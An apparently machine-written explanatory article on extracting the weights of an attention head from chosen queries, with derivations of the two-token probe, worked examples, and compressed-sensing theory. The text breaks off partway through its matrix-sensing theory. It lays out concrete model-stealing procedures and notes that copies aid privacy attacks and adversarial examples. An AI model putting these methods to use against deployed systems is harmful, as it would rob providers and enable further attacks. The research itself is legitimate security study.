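# Recovering neural network weights from chosen queries with compressed sensing and low-rank matrix sensing

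## Background: weights, queries and what can be recovered

A neural network computes an output from an input using a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which its developers set by training. Developers often keep the weights on their own servers and let users only send inputs and receive outputs. Weight recovery from queries means working out the weights from these inputs and outputs alone. The learner, meaning whoever attempts this, chooses the inputs freely and may base each choice on earlier outputs. A value query consists of sending the model one input and receiving a real number back. A method's query complexity is the number of value queries it needs.

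The problem has a short solution for the attention head, a building block of today's language models. A well-chosen input yields one linear equation about a hidden matrix. This matrix has low rank, so it is determined by far fewer numbers than it has entries. Compressed sensing reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries by exploiting some simplicity in the signal, and matrix sensing does the same for low-rank matrices. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to attention heads and gave what are, to their knowledge, the first provable guarantees for recovering softmax attention from value queries.

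### Why the weights matter

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, call a model white-box if users may download it and black-box if they can only query it. An attacker who makes a white-box copy of a black-box model no longer pays for each query, so the provider loses income meant to cover the cost of training. The copy may also leak private training data, because several known privacy attacks work better with access to the weights. Knowing the weights also makes it easier to evade a model used for security, such as a spam filter.

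*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes theft, where the attacker wants the model itself, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants a copy to prepare for something else. For example, the attacker can use the copy to find adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a wrong answer, and then try them on the original. More of them work on the original when the copy matches it closely.

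Identifiability also matters scientifically, because it limits what a network's behaviour can reveal about its internals. Parameters are identifiable when the input-output function determines them, up to stated symmetries. If two different sets of weights give the same output on every input, no experiment using only inputs and outputs can tell them apart, so behaviour can at best narrow the weights down to the family that computes the same function.

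### What counts as recovery

A learner usually cannot recover every weight exactly, however many queries it makes. Jagielski and colleagues give the standard example for networks of ReLU neurons, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying all the weights and the bias going into one neuron by a positive number c, and dividing the weights coming out of it by c, leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. Reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves the output unchanged. The most a learner can hope for is a functionally equivalent model, which gives the same output as the original on every possible input.

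Fidelity extraction and task-accuracy extraction are weaker goals and easier to reach. Fidelity extraction requires a copy that matches the original, including its mistakes, on inputs from a chosen distribution, while task-accuracy extraction only requires a copy that performs the same task well. Attackers usually pursue both by training a new network on the original's outputs. This can work well on ordinary inputs, but it guarantees nothing about unusual ones, and the new network's weights need not resemble the original's. Parameter recovery instead solves for the identifiable parameters, which makes the copy functionally equivalent to the original.

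No method can efficiently recover every network from queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k whose output is zero except on a tiny fraction of inputs. If each input coordinate can take p values, finding an input with nonzero output takes on the order of p^k queries. With 8-bit pixels (p = 256) and k = 10, a network with thirty hidden neurons would require about 10^24 queries. Every efficient method must therefore make an assumption that rules out such networks. For a single attention head, that assumption is mild.

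### A single attention head, step by step

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, handles text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector of d numbers. An attention head combines information from different tokens. Bhattamishra and colleagues study a simplified version, the single-head attention regressor, which takes any number N of vectors x_1, ..., x_N and returns one real number. The learner may submit any real vectors, which the text interface of a commercial chatbot does not allow.

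The computation has three steps.

1. Every token receives a score, s_i = x_i^T W x_N. Here W is the score matrix, a hidden d by d array, and x_N is the last token, which plays a special part in all the scores.
2. The softmax function converts scores into attention weights, α_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + ... + exp(s_N)). These are positive and sum to one, and a higher score means a larger share.
3. The output is the weighted sum α_1 x_1^T v + ... + α_N x_N^T v, where v is the value vector, a hidden list of d numbers that turns each token into a scalar.

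Practitioners call the last token the query token. This use of "query" is unrelated to a value query, which is an input sent to the model.

For example, let d = 2, let W have rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), and let v = (5, 1). Suppose the learner sends the token (1, 0) followed by (0, 1). The last token is (0, 1), so W x_N is the second column of W, (1, 2), and the two scores are 1 and 2. Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.27 and 0.73. The tokens contribute the scalars 5 and 1, so the output is 0.27 × 5 + 0.73 × 1, or about 2.08. If the order is reversed, W x_N becomes (3, 6), the token (0, 1) gets 95% of the weight, and the output drops to about 1.19. The learner sees only these two outputs and tries to recover the six numbers in W and v.

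Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that value queries determine both W and v exactly whenever v is not zero. A single-token query gives an equation for v alone, because the only token has weight one, and two-token queries then give the equations for W. If v = 0, the output is zero for every input, so W cannot be recovered.

### Why only W and v, and not the original weights

In practice, a head normally stores three projection matrices K, Q and V (for key, query and value) instead of W and v. Each has d columns and far fewer rows, and the number of rows is called the head dimension. The score of token x_i is the inner product of K x_i and Q x_N, which equals x_i^T K^T Q x_N, so the scores depend on K and Q only through W = K^T Q. Similarly, the head's output depends on V and an output vector w_o only through v = V^T w_o. Many implementations also divide the scores by the square root of the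 head dimension. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) includes that factor in W.

Merging loses only information that no query could have revealed. For any invertible matrix P whose size is the head dimension, replacing Q by PQ and K by (P^{-1})^T K leaves the product K^T Q unchanged, so every score and output also stays the same. In the small case above, K = (1, 2) and Q = (3, 1) give the stated W, but so do K = (0.5, 1) and Q = (6, 2). The pair V and w_o has the same freedom. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 2026) gives this change of variables for a complete transformer block, where scaling factors from the normalisation layers are also absorbed into the neighbouring matrices.

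Losing the original K and Q is harmless for most purposes. A thief who has W and v can reproduce the head on every input, and can split W into some K and Q if a piece of software requires them. The loss matters more to a researcher who wants to interpret the individual rows of Q, because those rows depend partly on accidents of training that don't affect the head's behaviour. If several heads have the same score matrix, their value vectors also can't be recovered individually, because only the sum of those vectors affects the output.

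### Rank and singular values

The factorisation W = K^T Q also limits the rank of W, and the savings in queries depend on this limit. The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. In the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), the second row is twice the first, so the rank is one. If the last entry were 3 instead of 2, neither row would be a multiple of the other, and the rank would be two.

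Every column of W = K^T Q is a linear combination of the columns of K^T, and K^T has only as many columns as the head dimension. The rank of W therefore cannot exceed the head dimension, which serves as the upper bound r. Bhattamishra and colleagues give 128 as a typical head dimension and 4096 or 8192 as typical token dimensions. With a head dimension of 128 and d = 4096, W has about 16.8 million entries, while K and Q together have about 1.05 million. The bound follows from the architecture and holds however the model was trained, so a learner who knows the head dimension can rely on it before sending any queries.

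Singular values describe a matrix in more detail than its rank does. A 2 by 2 matrix maps the unit circle to an ellipse, and its singular values are the lengths of the ellipse's half-axes. For the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2), they are about 7.07 and 0, because the circle collapses onto a line segment. Changing the last entry to 3 makes them about 7.41 and 0.41. The ellipse now has a small width, and the matrix is still close to one of rank one. The rank of a matrix of any size is the number of its nonzero singular values. Their sum, the nuclear norm, is about 7.07 for the first matrix and 7.81 for the second. Rank is awkward to compute with because it can jump when an entry changes slightly, while the nuclear norm changes smoothly enough for an optimiser to work with.

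### Chosen queries and random examples

Machine learning normally works from examples that the learner did not choose. A learner given random inputs and their outputs would look for W and v by minimising the prediction error. For attention, this problem is non-convex under the usual error measures, so a descent method may stop at a poor solution. Theorists have proved guarantees in this setting, but under strong assumptions about the data. Kim and Kim cite a 2025 result by Chen and Li on multi-head attention, which assumes inputs made of uniformly random signs and lets the learner see the whole output matrix. Their algorithm runs in time (dN)^O(H^3) for H heads and sequences of length N, and it produces approximate predictions rather than weights. With chosen queries, Bhattamishra and colleagues recover a single head exactly from O(d^2) scalar answers. The two results differ in what the learner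 sees and what it must produce, and Kim and Kim warn against comparing the figures directly, but the problem is still easier with chosen queries.

It comes from the learner's control over the softmax. In a random sequence of N tokens, every attention weight depends on all N scores. A learner who chooses the sequence can send only two tokens, so the attention weights depend on a single unknown, the difference between the two scores.

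Bhattamishra and colleagues point out that some very simple classes of functions are hard to learn even when the learner chooses the inputs. One example is the class of functions that are nonzero at a single secret input, where the learner can do little but try one input after another. They also compare the attention head with a ReLU network that has one hidden layer. The two have similar forms, each with one matrix, one vector and one nonlinearity, but the ReLU network has proved much harder to recover from queries.

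### Earlier work

In *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output* (1993), Fefferman and Markel proved that the complete output map of a tanh network with any number of layers determines its architecture and all its weights, up to reordering neurons and flipping signs. The proof requires some conditions to exclude coincidences, for instance that no weight is zero. It extends the output to complex inputs and infers the network's structure from the points where the output becomes infinite, so it doesn't give a finite list of queries that would recover the weights. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues showed how to extract a logistic regression model from the confidence it reports, 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + β))). Inverting this sigmoid function turns each answer into a linear equation in the d + 1 unknowns w and β, so d + 1 random queries almost always suffice. They demonstrated extraction on Amazon's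 commercial service, among others, using models they had trained there themselves. For two-layer ReLU networks with h hidden neurons, Milli, Schmidt and colleagues proved in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) that O(h log h) queries suffice if they return gradients, or O(dh log h) if they return only values, provided the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent.

Later attacks on ReLU networks mostly exploited their kinks, the points where a neuron switches on or off. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* that those methods do not apply to softmax, which has no kinks. But in February 2026, *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues) reported that neither smooth activation functions nor secret ones effectively prevent recovery.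 Bhattamishra and colleagues' single-head result appeared at the machine learning conference ICML the same year. By August, Wang and colleagues had algorithms for several heads at once, as did Kim and Kim, and in December Zheng and colleagues recovered complete synthetic transformer blocks with up to about a million parameters.

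## How a two-token query becomes one linear measurement

Bhattamishra and colleagues recover the value vector v first, because they need it to decode the answers that depend on W. Since a single token always has weight one, sending x alone returns x^T v. Sending e_i, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, returns the i-th entry of v. After d such queries, the learner knows v and can compute x^T v for any vector x without sending it.

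### Deriving the equation

With two tokens, softmax reduces to the sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). If the scores are s_1 and s_2, the first token's weight is exp(s_1) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s_1) gives 1/(1 + exp(−(s_1 − s_2))), which is σ(s_1 − s_2).

The learner now picks two vectors a and b, and sends the token a + b followed by the token b. The last token enters every score, so both scores contain the vector Wb:

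s_1 = (a + b)^T W b = a^T W b + b^T W b

s_2 = b^T W b

The term b^T W b appears in both and cancels in the difference. The first token therefore has weight α = σ(a^T W b), and the second token has the remaining 1 − α. The tokens contribute the scalars (a + b)^T v and b^T v, so the output is

y = α (a + b)^T v + (1 − α) b^T v = b^T v + σ(a^T W b) a^T v.

The learner chose a and b and already has v, which leaves a^T W b as the only unknown in this equation. Subtracting b^T v from the output and dividing by a^T v gives α. The inverse of the sigmoid is log(α/(1 − α)), so

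a^T W b = log(α / (1 − α)), where α = (y − b^T v) / (a^T v).

The output is a weighted average of b^T v and (a + b)^T v, and it lies a fraction α of the way from the first to the second. The learner knows both values in advance.

a^T W b is the sum of a_i b_j W_ij over all rows i and columns j. The learner chose the coefficients a_i b_j, so each query yields a linear equation in the d^2 unknown entries of W. These coefficients are the entries of the matrix ab^T. Every row of ab^T is a multiple of b^T, so the matrix has rank one (unless a or b is zero), and a^T W b is therefore called a rank-one measurement of W. The equation is exact for inputs of any size and does not rely on a linear approximation of the softmax near zero.

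### One query in numbers

Let both rows of W be (0.25, 1) and let v = (1, 2). The one-token queries (1, 0) and (0, 1) return 1 and 2, which gives the learner v. The learner then chooses a = (1, 1) and b = (1, −1), so the query is the token a + b = (2, 0) followed by the token b = (1, −1).

Inside the model, Wb is (−0.75, −0.75). The scores are −1.5 for the first token and 0 for the second, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.18243 and 0.81757. The tokens contribute the scalars 2 and −1, so the output is 0.18243 × 2 − 0.81757 × 1 = −0.4527.

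The learner sees only this last number and undoes the steps in reverse order. Subtracting b^T v = −1 gives 0.5473. Dividing by a^T v = 3 gives 0.1824, the attention weight of the first token. The inverse sigmoid of 0.1824 is log(0.1824/0.8176) = −1.5, which is a^T W b. In terms of the entries of W, the learner has found that

W_11 − W_12 + W_21 − W_22 = −1.5.

Many other matrices also satisfy this equation, such as the one with −1.5 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. One measurement rules out most candidates for W, but the learner needs to measure with other choices of a and b to identify the right one.

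### Why the first token is a + b

When the learner sends token u followed by token x, the weight of the first token is σ((u − x)^T W x). The query therefore measures W with u − x on the left and x on the right. To put a on the left and b on the right, the learner sends a + b followed by b, so it can choose the two sides independently.

Sending a and b, rather than a + b and b, would give (a − b)^T W b. This is still linear in W, but the vector to the left of W now depends on b. In the example above, with a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the learner would obtain W_12 − W_22, which is 0 because the two rows of W are equal. The shifted tokens (1, 1) and (0, 1) have scores 2 and 1, and the difference is W_12 = 1. The order of the tokens also matters. If b comes first and a + b last, both scores contain W(a + b), and the measurement becomes −a^T W (a + b).

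A learner who would otherwise send only the tokens e_1, ..., e_d needs the shift to determine W. When the last token is e_j, the scores of these tokens are entries of column j of W. Adding the same constant to the whole column raises all the scores equally and leaves the attention weights unchanged. For example, the learner could not tell whether both rows of W were (0.25, 1) or (0.25, 6), however long a sequence of these tokens it sent. Tokens such as e_i + e_j and 2e_j remove the ambiguity. The method therefore requires that the learner can send sums and multiples of vectors, not just items from a fixed list.

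This step also connects the probe to the attack by Tramèr and colleagues on logistic regression. If the learner fixes b and varies a, the attention weight σ(a^T W b) is exactly the output of a logistic regression model with weight vector Wb. Without the shift, the model would also have an intercept of −b^T W b. Logistic regression services returned the sigmoid's value directly, whereas the attention head multiplies it by a^T v and adds b^T v. The learner can undo both operations once it knows v. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average, and at most 113, to extract each of their logistic regression models.

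### Probes that reveal nothing

A probe reveals nothing about W if a^T v = 0, because the two tokens then contribute the same scalar and their weighted average equals that scalar whatever the weights are. For example, when v = (1, 2), the vector a = (2, −1) gives a^T v = 0, and with b = (1, −1) the output is −1 for every W. The learner knows v before designing the probes, so it can avoid such vectors. Drawing the entries of a independently from a normal distribution also works, because a^T v is then nonzero with probability one. A very small a^T v is harmless when the outputs are exact, but it magnifies any error in them.

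If v = 0, the head always outputs zero, so no choice of a can reveal anything about W. The learner discovers this in the first stage, when all d one-token queries return zero. Not knowing W hardly matters to someone who only wants a working copy, because any W produces the same output. Kim and Kim, who study models with several heads, exclude such heads from the set they try to recover.

A single nonzero entry in v is enough to recover all of W. Suppose v = (0, 2). Then a = e_1 fails because a^T v = 0, but a = e_1 + e_2 works because a^T v = 2. With b = e_j, this second choice measures W_1j + W_2j. The learner can measure W_2j separately with a = e_2 and subtract it to get W_1j. Bhattamishra and colleagues use this method in their analysis of inexact outputs, where they prefer probes built from the vectors e_i to random ones.

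### Why a hidden ReLU layer resists the same approach

A ReLU network with one hidden layer looks at first like an equally easy target. Leaving out bias terms, it computes

f(x) = u_1 ReLU(w_1^T x) + ... + u_h ReLU(w_h^T x),

where w_1, ..., w_h are the weight vectors of its h hidden neurons and u_1, ..., u_h are the output weights. In a two-token query to the attention head, there is one unknown inside one sigmoid, and the learner knows the factor in front of it. Here the output is a sum of h terms, each with its own unknown inside the ReLU and an unknown factor outside. Nobody can invert a sum without first separating its terms. Nor does the network have an equivalent of the one-token query, which bypasses W and reveals v alone, because every input passes through the hidden weights before it reaches the output weights.

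The two-neuron network ReLU(x_1) + ReLU(x_2) and the one-neuron network ReLU(x_1 + x_2) both return x_1 + x_2 whenever x_1 and x_2 are positive, so the learner cannot tell them apart with any number of queries in that region. At (1, −1), however, the first network returns 1 and the second returns 0, because the first network's second neuron is off while its first neuron is still on.

The general methods for ReLU networks look for such switches. The gradient at any point is the sum of u_i w_i over the neurons switched on there, so Milli and colleagues use binary search along a random line to find two nearby points with different gradients. If only one neuron switches between the points, the difference of the gradients is u_i w_i or −u_i w_i. In the small case above, moving from positive to negative x_2 while x_1 stays positive changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and the difference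 (0, 1) is the second neuron's weight vector. Finding the sign takes a separate step, because a neuron with weights w_i switches at the same place as one with weights −w_i. Inverting the sigmoid leaves no such ambiguity, because the sigmoid is strictly increasing and so each value of α corresponds to exactly one value of a^T W b.

Binary search can also miss a switch altogether. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give an example with one input and three neurons, this time with bias terms:

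F(x) = ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − c − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2c − δ).

This function is zero except between c and c + δ, where it forms a small triangular bump. The search compares the slope in the middle of an interval with the slopes at its ends. Unless one of these points lands on the bump, all three slopes are zero and don't indicate which half contains it. Finding the bump takes on the order of 1/δ queries, and δ can be arbitrarily small. Chen and colleagues nevertheless give a polynomial-time algorithm for every network with one hidden layer. It produces a network whose average squared error is small on normally distributed inputs, which is a weaker goal than recovering the parameters.

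Exact recovery is possible if the weights satisfy further conditions. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) assumes that the weights are in general position, which among other things keeps the switching points a minimum distance apart. It recovers a functionally equivalent network with one hidden layer from a number of queries proportional to hd, plus a search overhead that grows only with the logarithm of the required resolution. Since such a network has roughly hd weights, the difficulty with ReLU networks lies in finding where each neuron switches and in ruling out networks where the search fails, rather than in the number of queries. The attention head requires no search, and the only condition on its weights is that v is not zero.

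Tramèr and colleagues found the same contrast in practice. They treated the answers of several models as equations in the unknown parameters and solved them numerically. For a softmax regression with 530 parameters, 530 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on every test input. For a network with one hidden layer of 20 neurons and 2,225 parameters, 2,225 queries gave 98.68% agreement, and five times as many gave 99.96%. The hidden layer makes the fitting problem non-convex, so the copy can come close to the original without matching it exactly. A model that sums several attention heads poses a related problem, because each answer is a sum of several sigmoids.

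### Recovering the whole matrix column by column

Bhattamishra and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4.1 that the probe is enough to recover a single head's W exactly, using only linear algebra. They set b = e_j, so that Wb is the j-th column of W, and send d probes with different vectors a_1, ..., a_d. Each answer gives one linear equation in the d entries of that column. If the vectors a_k are linearly independent and every a_k^T v is nonzero, the equations have exactly one solution. Repeating this for every column takes d^2 two-token queries, and finding v takes d one-token queries, for a total of d + d^2.

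If no entry of v is zero, the learner can take the vectors e_1, ..., e_d as the probes and read off one entry of W at a time. For the example above, six queries recover all six unknown numbers:

| Tokens sent, in order | Output | Recovered number |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | v_1 = 1 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | v_2 = 2 |
| (2, 0), (1, 0) | 1.5622 | W_11 = 0.25 |
| (1, 1), (1, 0) | 2.1244 | W_21 = 0.25 |
| (1, 1), (0, 1) | 2.7311 | W_12 = 1 |
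| (0, 2), (0, 1) | 3.4621 | W_22 = 1 |

In the fourth row, for instance, a = (0, 1) and b = (1, 0). Subtracting b^T v = 1 from the output and dividing by a^T v = 2 gives 0.5622, whose inverse sigmoid is 0.25.

Random vectors work just as well. If the learner draws a_1, ..., a_d from a normal distribution, they are linearly independent with probability one, and the same d vectors can serve for every column. The learner can then fix all d + d^2 queries before seeing any answers and send them in one batch. Tramèr and colleagues noted the same advantage for logistic regression. If the learner instead chooses the probes after v is known, it can guarantee that every probe works.

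The method uses d + d^2 queries, one for each unknown in W and v. Kim and Kim's algorithm for several heads would use 4d^2 − 1 queries on a single head, about four times as many, because it has to handle sums that do not arise with one head. Theorem 4.1 assumes exact real outputs. With rounded outputs, the inverse sigmoid becomes unreliable when the attention weight is very close to 0 or 1. Zheng and colleagues list no numerical precision for the single-head method in their comparison of extraction results, so its exactness is a mathematical guarantee rather than a measured accuracy.

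Recovering each column separately takes d + d^2 queries, which is about 67.1 million at d = 8192, a size found in real models. Many of these queries are redundant when W has low rank, but column-by-column recovery doesn't use that structure. The probe also works with a general b, not just the vectors e_j, and each answer then combines entries from all the columns.

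## Why few measurements determine a low-rank matrix

W has d^2 unknown entries, so infinitely many matrices fit any set of fewer than d^2 linear measurements of it. But the learner also knows that the rank of W is at most r, and this can be enough to determine W. The theory of when it is enough began with sparse vectors, which have few nonzero entries, and the version for matrices follows it closely.

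### Sparse vectors

Suppose a vector x has d entries, at most s of them are nonzero, and the learner doesn't know which ones. The learner measures linear combinations of the entries, with coefficients drawn independently from a normal distribution. The central result of compressed sensing is that about s log(d/s) such measurements, up to a constant factor, determine x with high probability. With a million entries and s = 100, s log(d/s) is about 920. The logarithm comes from having to find the nonzero positions. There are at least (d/s)^s ways to choose s positions out of d, and the logarithm of that number is s log(d/s).

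Trying every choice of positions would take far too long. Instead, the learner picks the vector with the smallest sum of absolute values, |x_1| + ... + |x_d|, among those that match the measurements. This is a convex problem that a computer can solve efficiently. Recht, Fazel and Parrilo (2007), in *Guaranteed Minimum-Rank Solutions of Linear Matrix Equations via Nuclear Norm Minimization*, credit Candès and Tao, and Donoho, with the first proofs that this method often returns the sparsest solution.

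For example, let x = (0, 5, 0), and suppose the learner measures x_1 − x_2 = −5 and x_2 − x_3 = 5. Every vector that matches these measurements has the form (t, 5 + t, t). The sum of its absolute values is 2|t| + |5 + t|, which is smallest at t = 0, so the learner recovers x by minimising this sum. Minimising the sum of squares would give t = −5/3 and a vector with three nonzero entries.

The method works here because of the measurements' null space, the set of vectors whose measurements are all zero. In this example, it consists of the multiples of (1, 1, 1). Adding a nonzero (t, t, t) to x shrinks the one nonzero entry by at most |t| but raises the other two by 2|t| in total, so the sum of absolute values grows. Suppose the learner measures x_1 − 3x_2 and x_2 − x_3 instead. The null space then consists of the multiples of (3, 1, 1), where the first entry outweighs the other two combined.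 The vector (6, 0, 0) has the same measurements as (0, −2, −2), whose sum of absolute values is only 4, so the learner wrongly picks (0, −2, −2). Recovery fails when some vector in the null space has most of its weight on a few entries. Random measurements make that unlikely once there are enough of them.

### From entries to singular values

A low-rank matrix need not contain any zeros. The matrix whose rows are both (0.25, 1) has none, but its singular values are about 1.46 and 0. It is the list of singular values that is sparse. Recht and colleagues drew up a dictionary between the two problems, which includes these pairs:

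| Sparse vector | Low-rank matrix |
|---|---|
| number of nonzero entries | rank |
| sum of absolute values | nuclear norm |
| Euclidean length | Frobenius norm |
| no nonzero positions in common | orthogonal row and column spaces |

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of its squared singular values. From here on, the "length" of a matrix means its Frobenius norm.

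For a diagonal matrix, the two columns of the table describe the same quantities, since its singular values are the absolute values of its diagonal entries. Finding the sparsest vector that satisfies a set of linear equations is therefore a special case of finding the lowest-rank matrix that does. This special case is already NP-hard, so nobody expects to find an efficient algorithm that always solves the general problem. The convex substitute is to minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values. If every singular value is at most 1, this sum is at most the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank. Recht and colleagues cite a theorem that the nuclear norm is the largest convex function with this property on the set of such matrices, which makes it the best convex substitute for rank there.

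Minimising the nuclear norm instead of the rank can still give the wrong answer. Take the matrix with both rows (0.25, 1) again, and suppose the learner knows three of its entries and calls the fourth x. Only the correct value of x gives a matrix of rank one, so the three known entries are enough to determine x if the learner knows the rank is one. The square of a 2 by 2 matrix's nuclear norm is the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant. If the bottom left entry is missing, the square is 2.0625 + x^2 + 2|x − 0.25|, which is smallest at x = 0.25, the correct value. If the top right entry is missing, the square is 1.125 + x^2 + 0.5|x − 1|, which is also smallest at x = 0.25, but the correct value is 1.

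*ROP* (Cai and Zhang, 2013) describes a worse case for learners who see individual entries. If only one row of the matrix is nonzero, a learner who sees randomly chosen entries can recover the matrix only if those entries include the whole row, because no other entry gives any information about a missing one. Measurements that mix all the entries avoid this problem.

### How many measurements any method needs

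A d by d matrix of rank r has r(2d − r) degrees of freedom. Its factors K and Q contain 2rd numbers, but r^2 must be subtracted because inserting an invertible r by r matrix and its inverse between the factors doesn't change their product. A 100 by 100 matrix of rank 5 has 10,000 entries but only 975 degrees of freedom.

Candès and Plan (2010) show in *Tight oracle bounds for low-rank matrix recovery* that no method can recover every matrix of rank r from fewer than r(2d − r) linear measurements. They fix two matrices U and V, each with r orthonormal columns, and consider the linear space of all matrices of the form UX^T − YV^T, which has dimension r(2d − r). With fewer measurements, there is a nonzero matrix in this space whose measurements are all zero. The corresponding UX^T and YV^T are then different matrices of rank at most r with identical measurements, so no method can tell them apart.

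A learner with unlimited computing time can almost reach this lower limit. Eldar, Needell and Plan (2011), in *Unicity conditions for low-rank matrix recovery*, analyse a learner who can find the lowest-rank matrix that fits the measurements. For a family of random measurements, 2rd − r^2 + 1 are enough to recover any one fixed matrix, which is one more than the degrees of freedom. A single set of measurements that works for all matrices of rank r needs 4rd − 4r^2, the number of degrees of freedom of a matrix of rank 2r. The rank doubles because two matrices of rank r can differ by a matrix of rank 2r, and the measurements must give different results for every such pair. With d = 100 and r = 5, the two figures are 976 and 1,900.

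### The restricted isometry property

To prove that nuclear norm minimisation also succeeds, Recht and colleagues adapted a condition from compressed sensing, the restricted isometry property (RIP). Suppose the learner measures an unknown matrix X with known matrices A_1, ..., A_m, where the k-th measurement is the inner product of A_k and X, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. If the entries of every A_k are independent standard normal numbers, each measurement is a normal random number whose standard deviation is the length of X. The root mean square of the m measurements should therefore be close to that length. RIP at rank r requires that, with the same A_1, ..., A_m, the root mean square lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the length for every matrix of rank at most r. The smallest δ that works is δ_r.

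If δ_2r is below 1, two different matrices of rank at most r cannot have the same measurements. Their difference would be a nonzero matrix of rank at most 2r with all measurements zero, which RIP at rank 2r rules out.

Recht and colleagues prove that nuclear norm minimisation finds this unique matrix if δ_5r is below 1/10. In their proof, X_0 is the true matrix and R is the error in the answer, so all measurements of R are zero.

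1. Split R into R_0, of rank at most 2r, and R_c, whose row and column spaces are orthogonal to those of X_0. Nuclear norms add for orthogonal matrices, so R_c raises the nuclear norm of X_0 by its full amount. The answer's nuclear norm is no larger than that of X_0, so R_0 must offset the increase, and this is possible only if the nuclear norm of R_0 is at least that of R_c.
2. Cut R_c into pieces R_1, R_2, ... of rank at most 3r, beginning with the largest singular values. The lengths of R_2 and all later pieces then add up to at most √(2/3), or about 0.82, times the length of R_0.
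3. R_0 + R_1 has rank at most 5r, so the root mean square of its measurements is at least 1 − δ_5r times the length of R_0. The measurements of the other pieces come to at most 0.82(1 + δ_5r) times that length. When δ_5r is below 1/10, the first number is larger than the second, so the two parts cannot cancel. But the measurements of R are all zero. This is a contradiction unless R_0 = 0, and then R_c = 0 as well.

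Zhang (2015), in *High-dimensional Statistical Inference*, later found the sharp constants. When the condition is stated in squared lengths, δ_2r < √(1/2), or about 0.71, is enough for recovery, and no larger bound guarantees it in general.

Recht and colleagues showed that random normal matrices satisfy RIP when m is of order rd log d, and Candès and Plan removed the logarithm. For one fixed matrix, the probability that the average squared measurement differs from its expected value by more than a given percentage falls exponentially with m. To cover all matrices of rank r, it is enough to check a finite grid whose size grows exponentially with rd. If m is a large enough multiple of rd, the chance that even one grid point fails is small. Sparse vectors need a logarithm because the positions of their nonzero entries are a separate discrete unknown. Low-rank matrices don't need one because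 their row and column spaces vary continuously and are already counted in the degrees of freedom.

Most research on matrix sensing uses measurements with this property, the canonical special case according to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025). An attention head doesn't provide such measurements, because a two-token query returns the inner product of W with a rank-one matrix ab^T, while a matrix of independent normal numbers has rank d. The learner could write such a matrix as a sum of d rank-one matrices, one per column, and add up the d answers. But each measurement would then take d queries, so rd measurements would take rd^2, more than recovering W column by column.

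### Why rank-one measurements fail RIP

Bhattamishra and colleagues draw a_1, ..., a_m and b_1, ..., b_m independently from the standard normal distribution and measure a_k^T W b_k for each k. For a fixed matrix X, the average of (a_k^T X b_k)^2 over k is again close to the squared length of X when m is large. But RIP requires this for every low-rank matrix, including those that depend on the measurements.

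Suppose the matrix being measured is a_1 b_1^T, scaled to length 1. The vectors a_1 and b_1 each have length about √d, so the first measurement is the product of their lengths, or about d. The other measurements are independent of a_1 and b_1, and their squares average about 1. The average of all m squares is therefore about 1 + d^2/m, but RIP requires it to be close to 1. With d = 1,000 and m = 10,000, it is about 101. The first measurement stops dominating the average only when m is of order d^2, and with that many measurements the learner could have measured every entry of W.

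Full normal matrices pass the same test. The first measurement of a rank-one matrix of length 1 is at most about 2√d, the largest singular value of A_1. The square of this maximum adds only about 4d/m to the average, a small amount once m is a large multiple of d.

Cai and Zhang prove the failure formally. They consider the root mean square of the measurements for each rank-one matrix of length 1. For any t > 1, the ratio of the largest to the smallest is at least d/√(4tm) with a probability of at least 1 − 2e^(−d/4) − 8/(m(t − 1)^2). For d = 1,000, m = 10,000 and t = 2, the ratio is at least 3.5 with a probability above 99.9%. They attribute the problem to fourth powers. A measurement multiplies normally distributed entries of a and b, so its square is of fourth degree in those entries and occasionally takes very large values.

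The failure of RIP doesn't make W harder to recover, because RIP is sufficient for recovery but not necessary. The matrix a_1 b_1^T violates RIP because one of its measurements is too large, whereas recovery fails when different matrices have the same measurements, so that every measurement of their difference is zero. Cai and Zhang also rule out a weaker condition from the literature, which requires only that the expected average square of the measurements equal the matrix's squared length. Rank-one measurements meet this condition even when m = 1, but one measurement doesn't determine a matrix.

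### Averaging absolute values instead

Cai and Zhang's replacement is restricted uniform boundedness (RUB). It drops the squares and uses the average absolute measurement. A set of measurements satisfies RUB of order r with constants C_1 and C_2 if every nonzero matrix X of rank at most r satisfies

C_1 ‖X‖_F ≤ (|a_1^T X b_1| + ... + |a_m^T X b_m|) / m ≤ C_2 ‖X‖_F,

where ‖X‖_F is the length of X.

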